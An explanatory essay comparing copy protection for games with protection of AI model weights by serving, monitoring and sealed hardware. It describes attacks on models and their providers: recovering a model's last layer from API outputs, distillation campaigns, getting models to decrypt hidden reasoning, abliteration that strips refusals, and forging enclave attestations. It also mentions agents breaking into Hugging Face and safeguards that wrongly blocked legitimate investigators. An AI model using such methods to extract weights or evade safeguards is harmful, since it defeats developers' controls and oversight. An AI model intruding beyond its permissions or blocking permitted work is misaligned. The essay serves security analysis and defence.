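*Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (Aaronson, 2011) traces the difficulty to classical physics, in which anyone who can read information can copy it as often as they like. Copy protection on an ordinary computer is therefore impossible for a program entirely in the user's hands, even if the attacker's computing power is assumed to be limited. Measuring a quantum state generally destroys it, so Aaronson asked whether a publisher could sell a program as a quantum state that customers could run but not duplicate. He proved that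 this is possible in an idealised world where everyone can consult a certain quantum black box, but proposed explicit schemes only for very simple programs like the password checker.

Even quantum copy protection fails for a program that can be learned from its answers. A pirate could buy one copy, query it until they could write an equivalent, and give that away. Distillation, which trains one AI model on the answers of another, is a rough version of this. The customer would also need a quantum computer and a way to store the program's quantum state. When Aaronson wrote, laboratories could preserve such states for a few seconds or minutes at most.

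### How much obfuscation slows people down

Publishers use ordinary obfuscation, which has no security proof, and hope that it slows attackers. Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues measured its effect on people in *A Family of Experiments to Assess the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (2014). They ran five controlled experiments with undergraduate and graduate students from four universities. The students worked on decompiled code from two networked Java programs, a racing game and a chat client. Some students received plain code and others obfuscated code, and they either answered questions about how a program worked or changed it as an attacker would. The researchers recorded how many tasks the students got right and how efficiently they worked.

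One of the two techniques in the experiments replaces meaningful names in the code with meaningless ones. The other, opaque predicates, adds conditions whose outcome is always the same but hard for a reader to work out, so useless code looks as if it might matter. Renaming is much simpler, yet it did more to stop students from completing the attacks, so a technique that looks stronger in theory may delay a human reader less.

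These experiments are hard to extrapolate to a commercial game. Compiled Java keeps many of the programmer's names, while the machine code of a typical PC game has lost most of them before any obfuscation begins, so renaming would remove little. The students also worked on small programs in laboratory sessions, whereas cracking groups may spend weeks on one game and have years of practice. Ceccato and colleagues later studied professional penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, on three industrial programs, and ran a public challenge with eight attack tasks. Their qualitative account of how the attackers thought and worked is useful to designers, but a publisher can't use it to predict how many weeks a given protection will delay a crack.

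How long Denuvo's protection lasts can depend heavily on the attacker. Maruccia's *Developer delves into Denuvo DRM to run Hogwarts Legacy* describes how Maurice Heumann, a reverse-engineering expert who develops DRM himself, spent five months trying to understand the protection on *Hogwarts Legacy*. He made about 2,000 changes and got the game to load partially on a second, unauthorised computer, then stopped because he was satisfied. The cracker known as Empress had apparently removed Denuvo from the same game in a few days. The two times are not directly comparable, because Heumann and Empress had different aims and Empress had experience with Denuvo. Still, an estimate of the delay based only on Heumann's work would have been many times too long.

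*Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser et al., 2024) reviewed 571 papers on obfuscation and recorded 113 aspects of how they tested it. It concluded that the field has no accepted method of measuring a protection's strength, in part because attackers can reach the same goal by many routes. A score for how complicated the code has become covers at most the routes through that code, and an attacker may find a way around it.

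Barak regards this as the central weakness of obfuscation. He calls its security "fuzzy", meaning that the inventor makes vague claims, people rely on them, somebody breaks the scheme, and the inventor adjusts it or builds another. He would rather use a "hopeful adder", a function that usually returns the sum of two numbers, than a fuzzily secure component. If the adder never fails in many hours of testing, it will probably seldom fail in normal use. Months of testing a security component give no similar assurance, because an attacker will look for the cases the testers missed.

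### Language models as code analysts

Language models could change these times, since much of the work of opening a program is patient reading. In *Deconstructing Obfuscation*, Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi (2025) gave seven commercial models obfuscated assembly code (the human-readable form of a processor's instructions) and asked what it did. They tested three kinds of obfuscation, first separately and then together. The results ranged from complete success without human help to complete failure. Adding misleading branches gave the least protection, rearranging the order in which parts of the program run gave somewhat more, and replacing simple instructions with complicated equivalents gave the most. Every model failed when all three were combined.

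Those failures are weak evidence of what today's models could do. Newer models are considerably better at programming, and they don't have to open a program by themselves to be useful. A cracker can use one to label the routine parts of the code and check guesses, then concentrate on what remains. However, understanding one piece of obfuscated code is only part of making a working crack, and publishers can use the same models to write new protection more often.

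Even slightly faster cracking would matter to publishers. In the earlier example of the $50 million game, a crack after three weeks instead of six would double the loss, even though breaking the protection still required skilled work.

### Time to the first crack

Defenders of delay can reply that the impossibility proof does not establish how long a given program takes to open. The attack on the contrived program F takes moments, but opening a commercial game could take hours or years without contradicting the theorem. Even Barak grants that keeping a scheme secret seems a good way to prolong the time until someone finds a flaw in it, and that time is what a publisher pays for. Denuvo also operates through the cycle of breaking and rebuilding that he criticises. According to Schneier's 2017 post, the company had issued a series of "variants" since 2014, and a new version might give publishers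 some time before it was cracked, even after crackers had beaten the old one within a day.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the proof makes copy protection pointless, but it doesn't give publishers a reason to expect any particular delay. The delay depends on the fastest attacker. Suppose that ten crackers work independently on a game, that each would need 20 weeks on average, and that each cracker's chance of success stays the same from week to week. The first crack then arrives after two weeks on average, and the chance that the protection survives six weeks is e⁻³, or about 5 percent. With only one such cracker, the same protection would have about a 74 percent chance of surviving six weeks. A publisher can make the protection harder to crack but has little control over how many capable people try, and language models could increase both their number and their speed.

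Publishers with many games can tolerate this uncertainty if the protection earns back its cost on average and one early crack doesn't expose the other games. A developer with a single set of weights to protect can't rely on an average, because one early success gives the attacker the model for good.

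## The case for serving: software and models that stay with the provider

Users of a served model never receive the weights, so they cannot extract them from their own computers, even with unlimited time and full control of the machine. Cryptographers wanted obfuscation to reveal no more about a program than its outputs do, and a server achieves this by keeping the program off the user's computer. But many products that need a server keep little of importance on it, and the outputs can themselves be worth stealing.

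### Asking permission and doing the work

Some programs contact a server only to check for a licence, and a cracker can remove or spoof that check like any other. Other programs send the server work they can't do themselves, so they can't get the result without the connection.

In March 2010 Ubisoft released *Assassin's Creed II* for the PC and required players to stay connected to its servers, even to play alone. The servers also supplied small pieces of data that the game needed as the player advanced, which made them harder to bypass than an ordinary licence check. But every player received the same data, so crackers could collect it from a legitimate copy and supply it locally. By late April a cracking group had released a version that ran without Ubisoft's servers. An attack on the servers had already locked out some paying customers within days of the launch.

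In 2013, Electronic Arts said that its servers performed a significant share of the calculations in *SimCity*. Within two weeks of release, a player altered the game to run offline indefinitely. The player could do this because the city simulation ran on the player's own computer. The servers stored saved cities and handled dealings between neighbouring ones, and the altered game lost those functions. Maxis, the studio that made the game, added an official offline mode a year later, after more than six months of work to move the regional functions to the player's machine.

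*World of Warcraft*, which Blizzard launched in 2004, depends far more on its servers. Players install the maps, artwork and sounds, but the servers determine how creatures behave, who wins a fight and what the winner receives, so the installed files alone are not a playable game. Volunteers therefore wrote replacement servers, working out the rules from network traffic and from watching the game, and corrected them for years. One of these, Nostalrius, was built without Blizzard's server program and had about 150,000 active accounts, by its operators' count, when they closed it in 2016 under legal threat from Blizzard.

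People could collect Ubisoft's replies because there were few of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible twenty-token prompts, so nobody can record a language model's answer to each. An imitator has to collect a sample of the model's behaviour and build another system that behaves similarly, much as the *World of Warcraft* volunteers did.

### One request to a served model

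Suppose a customer asks a served model to find the mistake in a spreadsheet formula. The customer's software sends the text over an encrypted connection, with a key that identifies the account. The provider checks that the account is valid and within its limits. It may also run a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise forbidden requests, before the main model processes the request.

The provider then splits the text into tokens, adds its own instructions and runs the model on its own chips. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The provider's software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Before answering, many current models generate a long chain of reasoning, which the provider hides or summarises. Another classifier may check the answer before the customer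 receives it.

A 500-token answer from a model is about two kilobytes of text and contains none of the model's weights. The file for a trillion-weight model is two terabytes, a billion times as large.

### Controls that depend on the server

The provider can decide who uses a served model and for what. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to its Claude models in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its systems can demand proof of identity when an account shows signs of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country. Anthropic bans accounts that fail this check. Its classifiers also block individual requests.

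Monitoring can reveal misuse that no single request would show. Anthropic found that an app studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps it advertised as fully human. In one two-week period, the personas talked to at least 25,000 real people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so Claude's training to refuse harmful requests did little to stop this. Anthropic had to look at the operation as a whole before it banned the accounts.

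The provider can also fix a weakness after release, for every customer at once. For example, attackers had been trying to expose Claude's hidden reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation. With a model called Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from making such edits.

These controls work only as well as the provider can recognise misuse. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that monitoring by the leading American companies has had mixed success, and that they have to balance prevention against easy access. Strict filters also stop legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, safeguards on advanced closed models wrongly flagged the reverse engineering by Hugging Face's investigators as an attack. The investigators used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to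 manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Once people have downloaded a model, the identity checks, monitoring, bans and compulsory repairs no longer apply. Users can also remove the refusals trained into the weights, a process known as abliteration. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under that search term, though many are probably variants of one another. A licence can still forbid certain uses, but the developer has to find the offender before it can sue.

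Researchers have tried to build access control into the weights, so that a model works only for someone with a secret key. *Preventing AI Misuse* reviews four attempts, all on small image classifiers. In one, the researchers trained a model on images whose pixels they had shuffled according to a key. The model classified 94.7 percent of images correctly with the right key and 25.8 percent with a wrong one, compared with 95.5 percent for an ordinary model. But a thief could retrain the model on just 2 percent of the original training data and raise its accuracy by 20 percentage points. Authorised users also need the key on their own machines, so the method still has the basic problem of copy protection.

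### Recovering one layer from the answers

The main objection to serving is that answers leak information about the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used only queries to recover an entire layer of weights from models that OpenAI was selling at the time.

They targeted the last layer, which turns the model's internal state, a list of h numbers, into a score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

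scores = W × state

W is a table of weights with l rows and h columns, and l is much larger than h. GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, whereas the open LLaMA models of the time had internal states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. A full set of scores, one per token, can therefore vary in only h independent ways. If someone collects the scores for many prompts, each new set after the first h is a combination of the earlier ones. In a test on Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the number of independent sets stopped rising at 2,048, the true size of its internal state. The same scores also reveal W, up to an unknown h-by-h transformation that mixes its columns.

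Providers did not show customers the full scores, but OpenAI's interface showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the chances of particular tokens. The researchers combined these two features to work out the full scores. With OpenAI's permission, they extracted the last layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12. Finding just the size of the internal state cost $200 for one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and $800 for another. They estimated that extracting the last layer of these two versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000 respectively, but did not do so.

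One layer is a small part of a large model. If W has 100,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains a billion numbers, a thousandth of the weights in a trillion-weight model. Carlini and colleagues had no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, because the calculations there are non-linear and the simple algebra no longer applies. They also knew of no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered.

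After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The defences the researchers proposed would all take something away from customers. Forbidding the two features in the same query, for instance, would make the attack ten times as expensive, but some developers had legitimate reasons to combine them. Still, a provider can make such a change for models it has already released, whereas a game publisher can improve the protection only on its next version, because crackers will still have the old one.

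### Distillation

An imitator may not need the weights if another model can learn to give similar answers. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, saves the answers, and trains a second model, the student, to reproduce them. In the simplest version, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(next token | prompt and answer so far)

Here p is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher produced, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the saved answers. If p were always 1, the loss would be zero and the student would reproduce every saved answer exactly. The developer wants the student to answer new prompts as the teacher would. Whether it does depends on how varied the saved answers are and how capable the student was before training.

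AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Their terms of service forbid customers to distil the models without permission, a practice that OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls adversarial distillation. OpenAI began raising the problem privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). In a February 2026 disclosure to a US House committee, quoted by Just Security, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs automatically and had hidden behind third-party routing services.

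The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Google's Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google detected the campaign as it happened and did not name a culprit. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's September report described much larger campaigns. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI disclosed a campaign that July with people linked to Moonshot at its core.

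| Attributed to | Source | Period | Accounts | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, Moonshot, DeepSeek | Anthropic, February 2026 | Weeks to months | About 24,000 | Over 16 million, including 13 million by MiniMax |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, September 2026 | May to July 2026 | More than 3,500 at the peak | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | Anthropic, September 2026 | May to July 2026 | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | Over 23 million |
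| DeepSeek | Anthropic, September 2026 | 14 days in July 2026 | Not given | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | Anthropic, September 2026 | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 273 in one ten-day operation | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | Anthropic, September 2026 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | More than 1,500 | Over 400,000 |
| People linked to Moonshot, possibly others | Tom's Hardware, on OpenAI's post | July 2026 | More than 4,000 | 16,000 extraction attempts |

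These figures come from the companies that served the models, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic has "high confidence" in its attributions, which rest on evidence such as network addresses and account data that matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also has a political interest in the accusation, because it supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China and cites distillation as a reason. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the American companies face accusations of training on other people's data without permission.

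In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the same general charge in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and called distillation the core of those companies' development strategy. They also listed GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the R1 release, which the agencies date to early 2025. The claim makes sense only if they mean later versions of R1 and V3.

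### The hidden reasoning

Many of these campaigns sought the teacher's reasoning, because it shows a student how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. OpenAI gave each customer's software an encrypted copy of the reasoning, without the key, to return with the next request so that OpenAI did not have to store it. According to Tom's Hardware, the July operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to decrypt it. OpenAI's own system could decrypt the copy for them, so they did not have to break the encryption.

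Independent researchers had used a similar method on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. They gave a frontier model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model, which wrote it out in plain text. After the providers acknowledged their report, the researchers could no longer reproduce the attacks. Customers still had the encrypted files, but the providers had changed how their servers handled them.

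OpenAI later tested its newer defences with automated attacks from six models. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

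These are OpenAI's own tests, and an average can understate the danger from an attacker who learns from each attempt. Anthropic describes a lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the lab used the few that worked to launch a larger campaign. An attacker who finds a method that usually works can keep using it until the provider notices.

### How close a distilled model comes

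Distillation produces a new model with its own weights. The distiller needs a base model to start from, and chips and engineers to train it. A thief who copies the weight file immediately gets everything the original can do, including abilities nobody thought to test, while a distiller gets an approximation that is likely to be best on prompts like those in the sample.

Simple models can be cheap to approximate. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports imitating commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search, for less than $300. The training data cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. Cohere's model was easier to imitate, probably because the researchers could guess which public model it was based on and start from the same one. These results do not carry over directly to frontier models, because an embedding model returns its complete output for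 every text, whereas a chat model returns only the tokens it picked.

In an experiment more relevant to frontier models, OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other from the summaries and answers that ordinary users see. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that the student with the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. OKdiario adds that, after further training, this student led only at the highest level of computing power tested and fell behind the other at lower levels. Hiding the reasoning may therefore limit what a distiller gains, but by less than the first result suggests. In these accounts, both students learned from the teacher, so the experiment does not show how much distillation contributed overall.

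The size of the gain is also unknown in the disclosed cases. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the labs had made "meaningful" gains but that Anthropic could not quantify them precisely. In its September report, Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

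Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to separate distillation from a developer's own work. The three agencies allege that Moonshot trained it on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, while Moonshot denied in July that distillation had produced the model. Moonshot says K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If that is right, imitating Fable 5 can't fully explain K3's performance on that task, though it might still have saved Moonshot months of work on others.

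An imperfect copy can also be dangerous in ways the original is not. The original's classifiers and account checks stay with its provider, and the copy may not learn the original's refusals. Anthropic reports that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the saved exchanges contain little about those tasks, because general reasoning ability carries over.

### Slower and more expensive distillation

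According to 新智元, OpenAI wants distillers to get less material, more slowly and at higher cost. This is also delay-based protection, but the provider can watch the attack and respond to it. OKdiario reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of suspected accounts a week.

Distillers respond by spreading their requests over more accounts. At its peak, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba sent nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, and a limit on each account would reduce it sharply. Moonshot's ten-day operation sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. That is five or six per account per day, fewer than many honest customers send.

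A rough calculation shows how much a limit could slow a distiller who needs ten million exchanges:

| Accounts | Exchanges per account per day | Time for ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 860 | About 3 days |
| 20,000 | 6 | About 12 weeks |
| 5,000 | 6 | About 11 months |

The middle row is feasible. Proxy networks resell access through invented accounts or other people's accounts, and Anthropic found one that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. A distiller who needs only a million exchanges could finish in a tenth of the time. No provider could limit every customer to six requests a day, because a programmer's AI agent can send hundreds. The provider therefore has to find and limit suspicious accounts, while the distiller tries to make their accounts look ordinary.

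Bans also hinder distillers, but they can get replacement accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Distillers can also switch models when one has stronger safeguards. Zhipu gave up on extracting cyber abilities from Fable and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival company's model, because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards.

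Delay gives some protection here because providers keep replacing the teacher model. During MiniMax's campaign, Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A distiller who needs eleven months to collect a sample will probably finish after the provider has replaced the model, while one who needs three days can sample every new release.

The three agencies also recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Dodd's delayed sabotage of altered *Spyro* copies worked on the same principle and carried the same risk of false alarms. If a provider wrongly suspects one in a thousand of ten million honest customers, 10,000 people will receive worse answers without knowing why, whereas a banned customer can at least appeal.

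### What customers give up

The monitoring that lets a provider catch distillers also lets it see its customers' work. Anthropic learned that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and saving the answers for training, while the customers thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek's models. The material that reached Anthropic included surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, China, and working passwords or keys for a Russian government database. Someone who runs a model locally doesn't have to trust a provider with their data or take its word for which model produced the answer.

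Customers of a served model also depend on a connection. *Preventing AI Misuse* gives self-driving cars as a case where network delays rule out serving. A half-second delay is a minor nuisance for a chatbot, but an outage stops all work that depends on it, just as an outage in 2010 stopped people from playing *Assassin's Creed II*.

The provider can also end the service. Ubisoft closed the servers for *The Crew*, a racing game from 2014, at the end of March 2024, and people who had bought it could no longer play it, even alone. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for paying users within days after many of them complained. In the meantime, they had no copy of their own to run. A hospital with confidential records, or a laboratory that has to repeat an analysis with the same model years later, may want the weights on its own machines.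 A developer that relies on serving has to turn such customers away.

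## The case for sealed hardware: running protected weights on a customer's machine

Some customers can't rely on a server, such as a hospital with confidential records or a phone user without a signal. Sealed hardware might let a developer ship weights to these customers without letting them read the file. A dongle can hide only a small piece of a program, but the newest server chips can run an entire model behind a barrier meant to keep out even the machine's owner.

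### Weights in phone apps

Phone apps have long carried models without such a barrier. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone, for tasks such as recognising faces and reading bank cards. In 602 of these (41 percent), the developers had not encrypted the models at all, so anyone who downloaded and unpacked the app could copy them.

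The researchers then tried 82 of the apps that seemed to encrypt their models, and got the machine-learning feature to run in 29. They extracted a decrypted model from 18 of the 29, or 62 percent (their paper gives 66 percent). They used simple tools to show what an attacker of modest skill could do. As with an encrypted game, the phone had to decrypt the model before using it, and the phone's owner could then read the model from memory.

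Many developers had bought their models from the same few suppliers. In all, 347 apps used the same models and the same protection as the 18 apps, so extracting one model could expose many products, as in a class break.

Phones at the time already had a sealed area for small secrets, but it was poorly suited to running models. More than half of the 1,468 apps used the graphics processor for speed, which code in the sealed area could not easily do. The models were also tiny by today's standards, between 160 kilobytes and 20 megabytes. The 41 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to the apps of 2026.

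### From an encrypted file to an answer

Confidential computing is meant to protect data while a chip is working on it. The chip sets aside a sealed area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, whose memory even the operating system can't read. Nvidia extended this protection to AI chips with its H100, which it began shipping in 2023. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer could use an enclave to run a model on someone else's machine:

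1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted file to the customer. The key stays on a separate key server.
2. The customer's machine starts an enclave containing a small program that can load and run models. The hardware computes a fingerprint of this program and of the system software beneath it.
3. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the public key. This statement is the attestation.
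4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. If both are right, it encrypts the weight key with the enclave's public key and sends it back, so only that enclave can use it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights, runs the model on the customer's input and releases only the answer.

The customer can copy the encrypted file freely, but *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, from the software company Red Hat, calls such a file "inert" until it reaches an approved machine. The chip also does its arithmetic on decrypted numbers, which avoids the enormous overhead of computing on encrypted data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider that technique too immature for running AI models.

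Ordinary copy protection depends on hiding how the program works, but here the loading program can be public. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want everyone involved to be able to inspect it, so the developer can confirm that it doesn't leak the weights and the customer can confirm that it doesn't leak their data. Because whoever compiles the program could add something that isn't in the source code, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that each side build it independently and check that the results match exactly.

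The key server also lets the developer keep some of the control it normally loses with a local copy. The developer can refuse to release the key the next time the machine starts, and can withdraw approval from a loading program found to have a flaw. If the developer doesn't withdraw approval, an attacker can start the old program and exploit the flaw. A customer with no outside connection needs a key server on site, perhaps in an enclave of its own. The developer then can't withdraw the key remotely, and an attacker may be able to keep using a flawed version, much as crackers can keep an old version of a game.

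### What the makers promise

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which neither the developer nor the company that owns the machine has to trust the other with its secrets. They assume that an attacker may control everything outside the enclave, including the operating system and the network. One use they list is installing a model on a customer's premises without sharing it with the customer.

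Google already sells something close to this. Since 2025 it has offered its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, which customers can install in their own data centres, with or without an internet connection. The system uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips with confidential computing. Nvidia says this protects the customer's prompts and training data from outsiders, and Google's model from anyone who might copy or alter it.

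These promises apply only where the hardware supports them. When Jang compared the available chips in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support them. Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and Jang points out that weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or building that holds them.

Intel and AMD, whose processors provide many of the enclaves, make a narrower promise. They aim to keep out other software on the machine, including the operating system and any hypervisor, so that a business can rent a server without trusting the cloud company's administrators. They don't promise to keep out someone who can open the server and attach equipment to it.

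### Attacks with physical access

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, an attack that defeated the latest enclaves from both makers. The attacker must attach a small device to the server's memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to CyberInsider. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the attacker also needs control of the operating system and that the attack takes about three minutes. The machine's owner can attach the device and control the operating system with little difficulty.

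The researchers extracted secret keys, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations, from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that these keys also compromised Nvidia's confidential computing. According to SecurityWeek, Nvidia's protection relied on the processor's enclave, so the researchers could run AI workloads without protection while the attestation still appeared valid.

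This undermines the fourth step of the procedure above. A key server that receives a forged attestation may send the weight key to an ordinary machine, whose owner can then decrypt the file. The thief might not need to attack the machine on which the model was installed. A signing key from another trusted machine could be enough, unless the developer releases weights only to machines it has registered. The researchers broke the check on which a frontier model's protection would depend, though they did not steal such a model.

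Two similar attacks had appeared a few weeks earlier. Battering RAM used a device that cost about $50 and WireTap a setup that cost less than $1,000, but both worked only on servers with an older type of memory. Unmitigated Risk, a blog with a timeline of confidential computing, also lists attacks that needed no added hardware. CacheWarp broke one of AMD's protections in 2023, and HyperTheft recovered model weights in 2024 by observing an enclave's encrypted memory. Chip makers can often fix such flaws with an update, but anyone who has already copied the weights will still have them.

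Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, but neither intends to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Both companies say physical attacks lie outside the threat model, the list of attacks the product is designed to stop. This is reasonable for the cloud customers they had in mind, because a cloud company guards its buildings and would lose a lot of business if its technicians were caught attaching devices to its servers.

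### The customer's building

The vendors' exclusion matters much more when the machine is in the building of the customer it is meant to keep out. In the provider's data centre, an attacker has to get past guards or recruit an employee, then work near colleagues and cameras. Even three minutes can be risky there. A customer controls who enters its server room, and can tell the developer that the machine is down for maintenance, then work on it for months. It can also buy the same processors separately and practise on them until the attack works.

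The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite, aims to make opening an enclave "not an economically or logically viable attack", rather than impossible. Needing $1,000 of equipment may make an attack unviable if the target is one company's payroll data and the thief also has to get into a guarded building. The attack is still viable if the target is weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce and the thief is a customer who owns the building.

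A business customer is less dangerous than an anonymous cracker because the developer knows who it is, can choose whom to supply and can sue. The developer can also regain some ability to detect tampering by requiring seals, cameras and surprise inspections in the contract, or by using an enclosure that erases its keys when opened. A bank, for example, has little reason to risk its reputation by stealing a model it can already use, but its employees, its maintenance contractors or an intruder could still steal it.

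The risk grows with the number of customers because one leak is enough. Suppose a developer installs a model at 50 sites, and each has an independent 1 percent chance per year that someone there extracts the weights. The chance of at least one leak in the first year is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent

The chance of a leak within three years is about 78 percent. For a developer that supplies only two sites, with the same risk at each, it is about 6 percent.

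RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes running models in purpose-built data centres rather than distributing machines among customers. To protect the models from the most capable states, these data centres would have strictly separated parts and links that can carry data in only one direction. This would suit governments that can build or share such a facility, but not a clinic that wants a single server on site.

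### The December 2026 encryption warnings

Sealed hardware also relies on cryptography, and somebody may still find a shortcut in it. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told agencies that work with national security systems to upgrade their encryption because of discoveries by frontier AI companies. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA called these discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". But the NSA and two other government bodies also said that the recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

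OpenAI and Anthropic then disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected schemes or publish their methods, but they said the weaknesses don't affect the official American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

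The evidence suggests that the flaws affect elliptic curve cryptography, particularly with 256-bit keys. Head Topics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography* relays an NBC News report, based on an unnamed source, that the research sharply shortened the time attackers would need to break two common curves, P-256 and Curve25519. The source said the flaws do not affect RSA, an older scheme. But the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

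Browser makers have acted as if P-256 were at risk. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting the P-256 keys that certificate authorities use to vouch for websites' identities. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, understood that attacks using ordinary computers had advanced substantially but had no inside information, according to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026). The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi saw nothing in these moves to indicate a practical break of P-256, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*.

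Breaking the elliptic curve P-256 would not help someone who has stolen only the encrypted weight file. Developers encrypt large files with a symmetric cipher such as AES, which uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt and does not involve elliptic curves.

The danger is in the steps that deliver the key. Help Net Security's *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026) distinguishes key agreement, which lets two computers establish a shared secret, from signatures, which let one verify the other's identity. Confidential computing systems need both and often use elliptic curves for them.

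An attacker who records the delivery of a weight key and later breaks the scheme that protected the key can decrypt their copy of the weights, however strong AES is. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have warned that attackers might "harvest now, decrypt later". If the developer switches to a stronger scheme and encrypts the weights again under a new key, this protects only future deliveries, because the attacker still has the old file and the old recording.

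A broken signature scheme would let an attacker forge attestations from then on. Intel signs its attestations with P-256, while AMD uses a 384-bit curve. An attacker who could break P-256 at a reasonable cost could impersonate an Intel enclave without physical access to one, so guarding the data centre would not stop them. Developers can prevent this by moving to a stronger signature scheme before anyone has a practical attack, provided their installed chips can use it. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer quoted by Head Topics, thinks stronger curves and RSA could serve as a stopgap.

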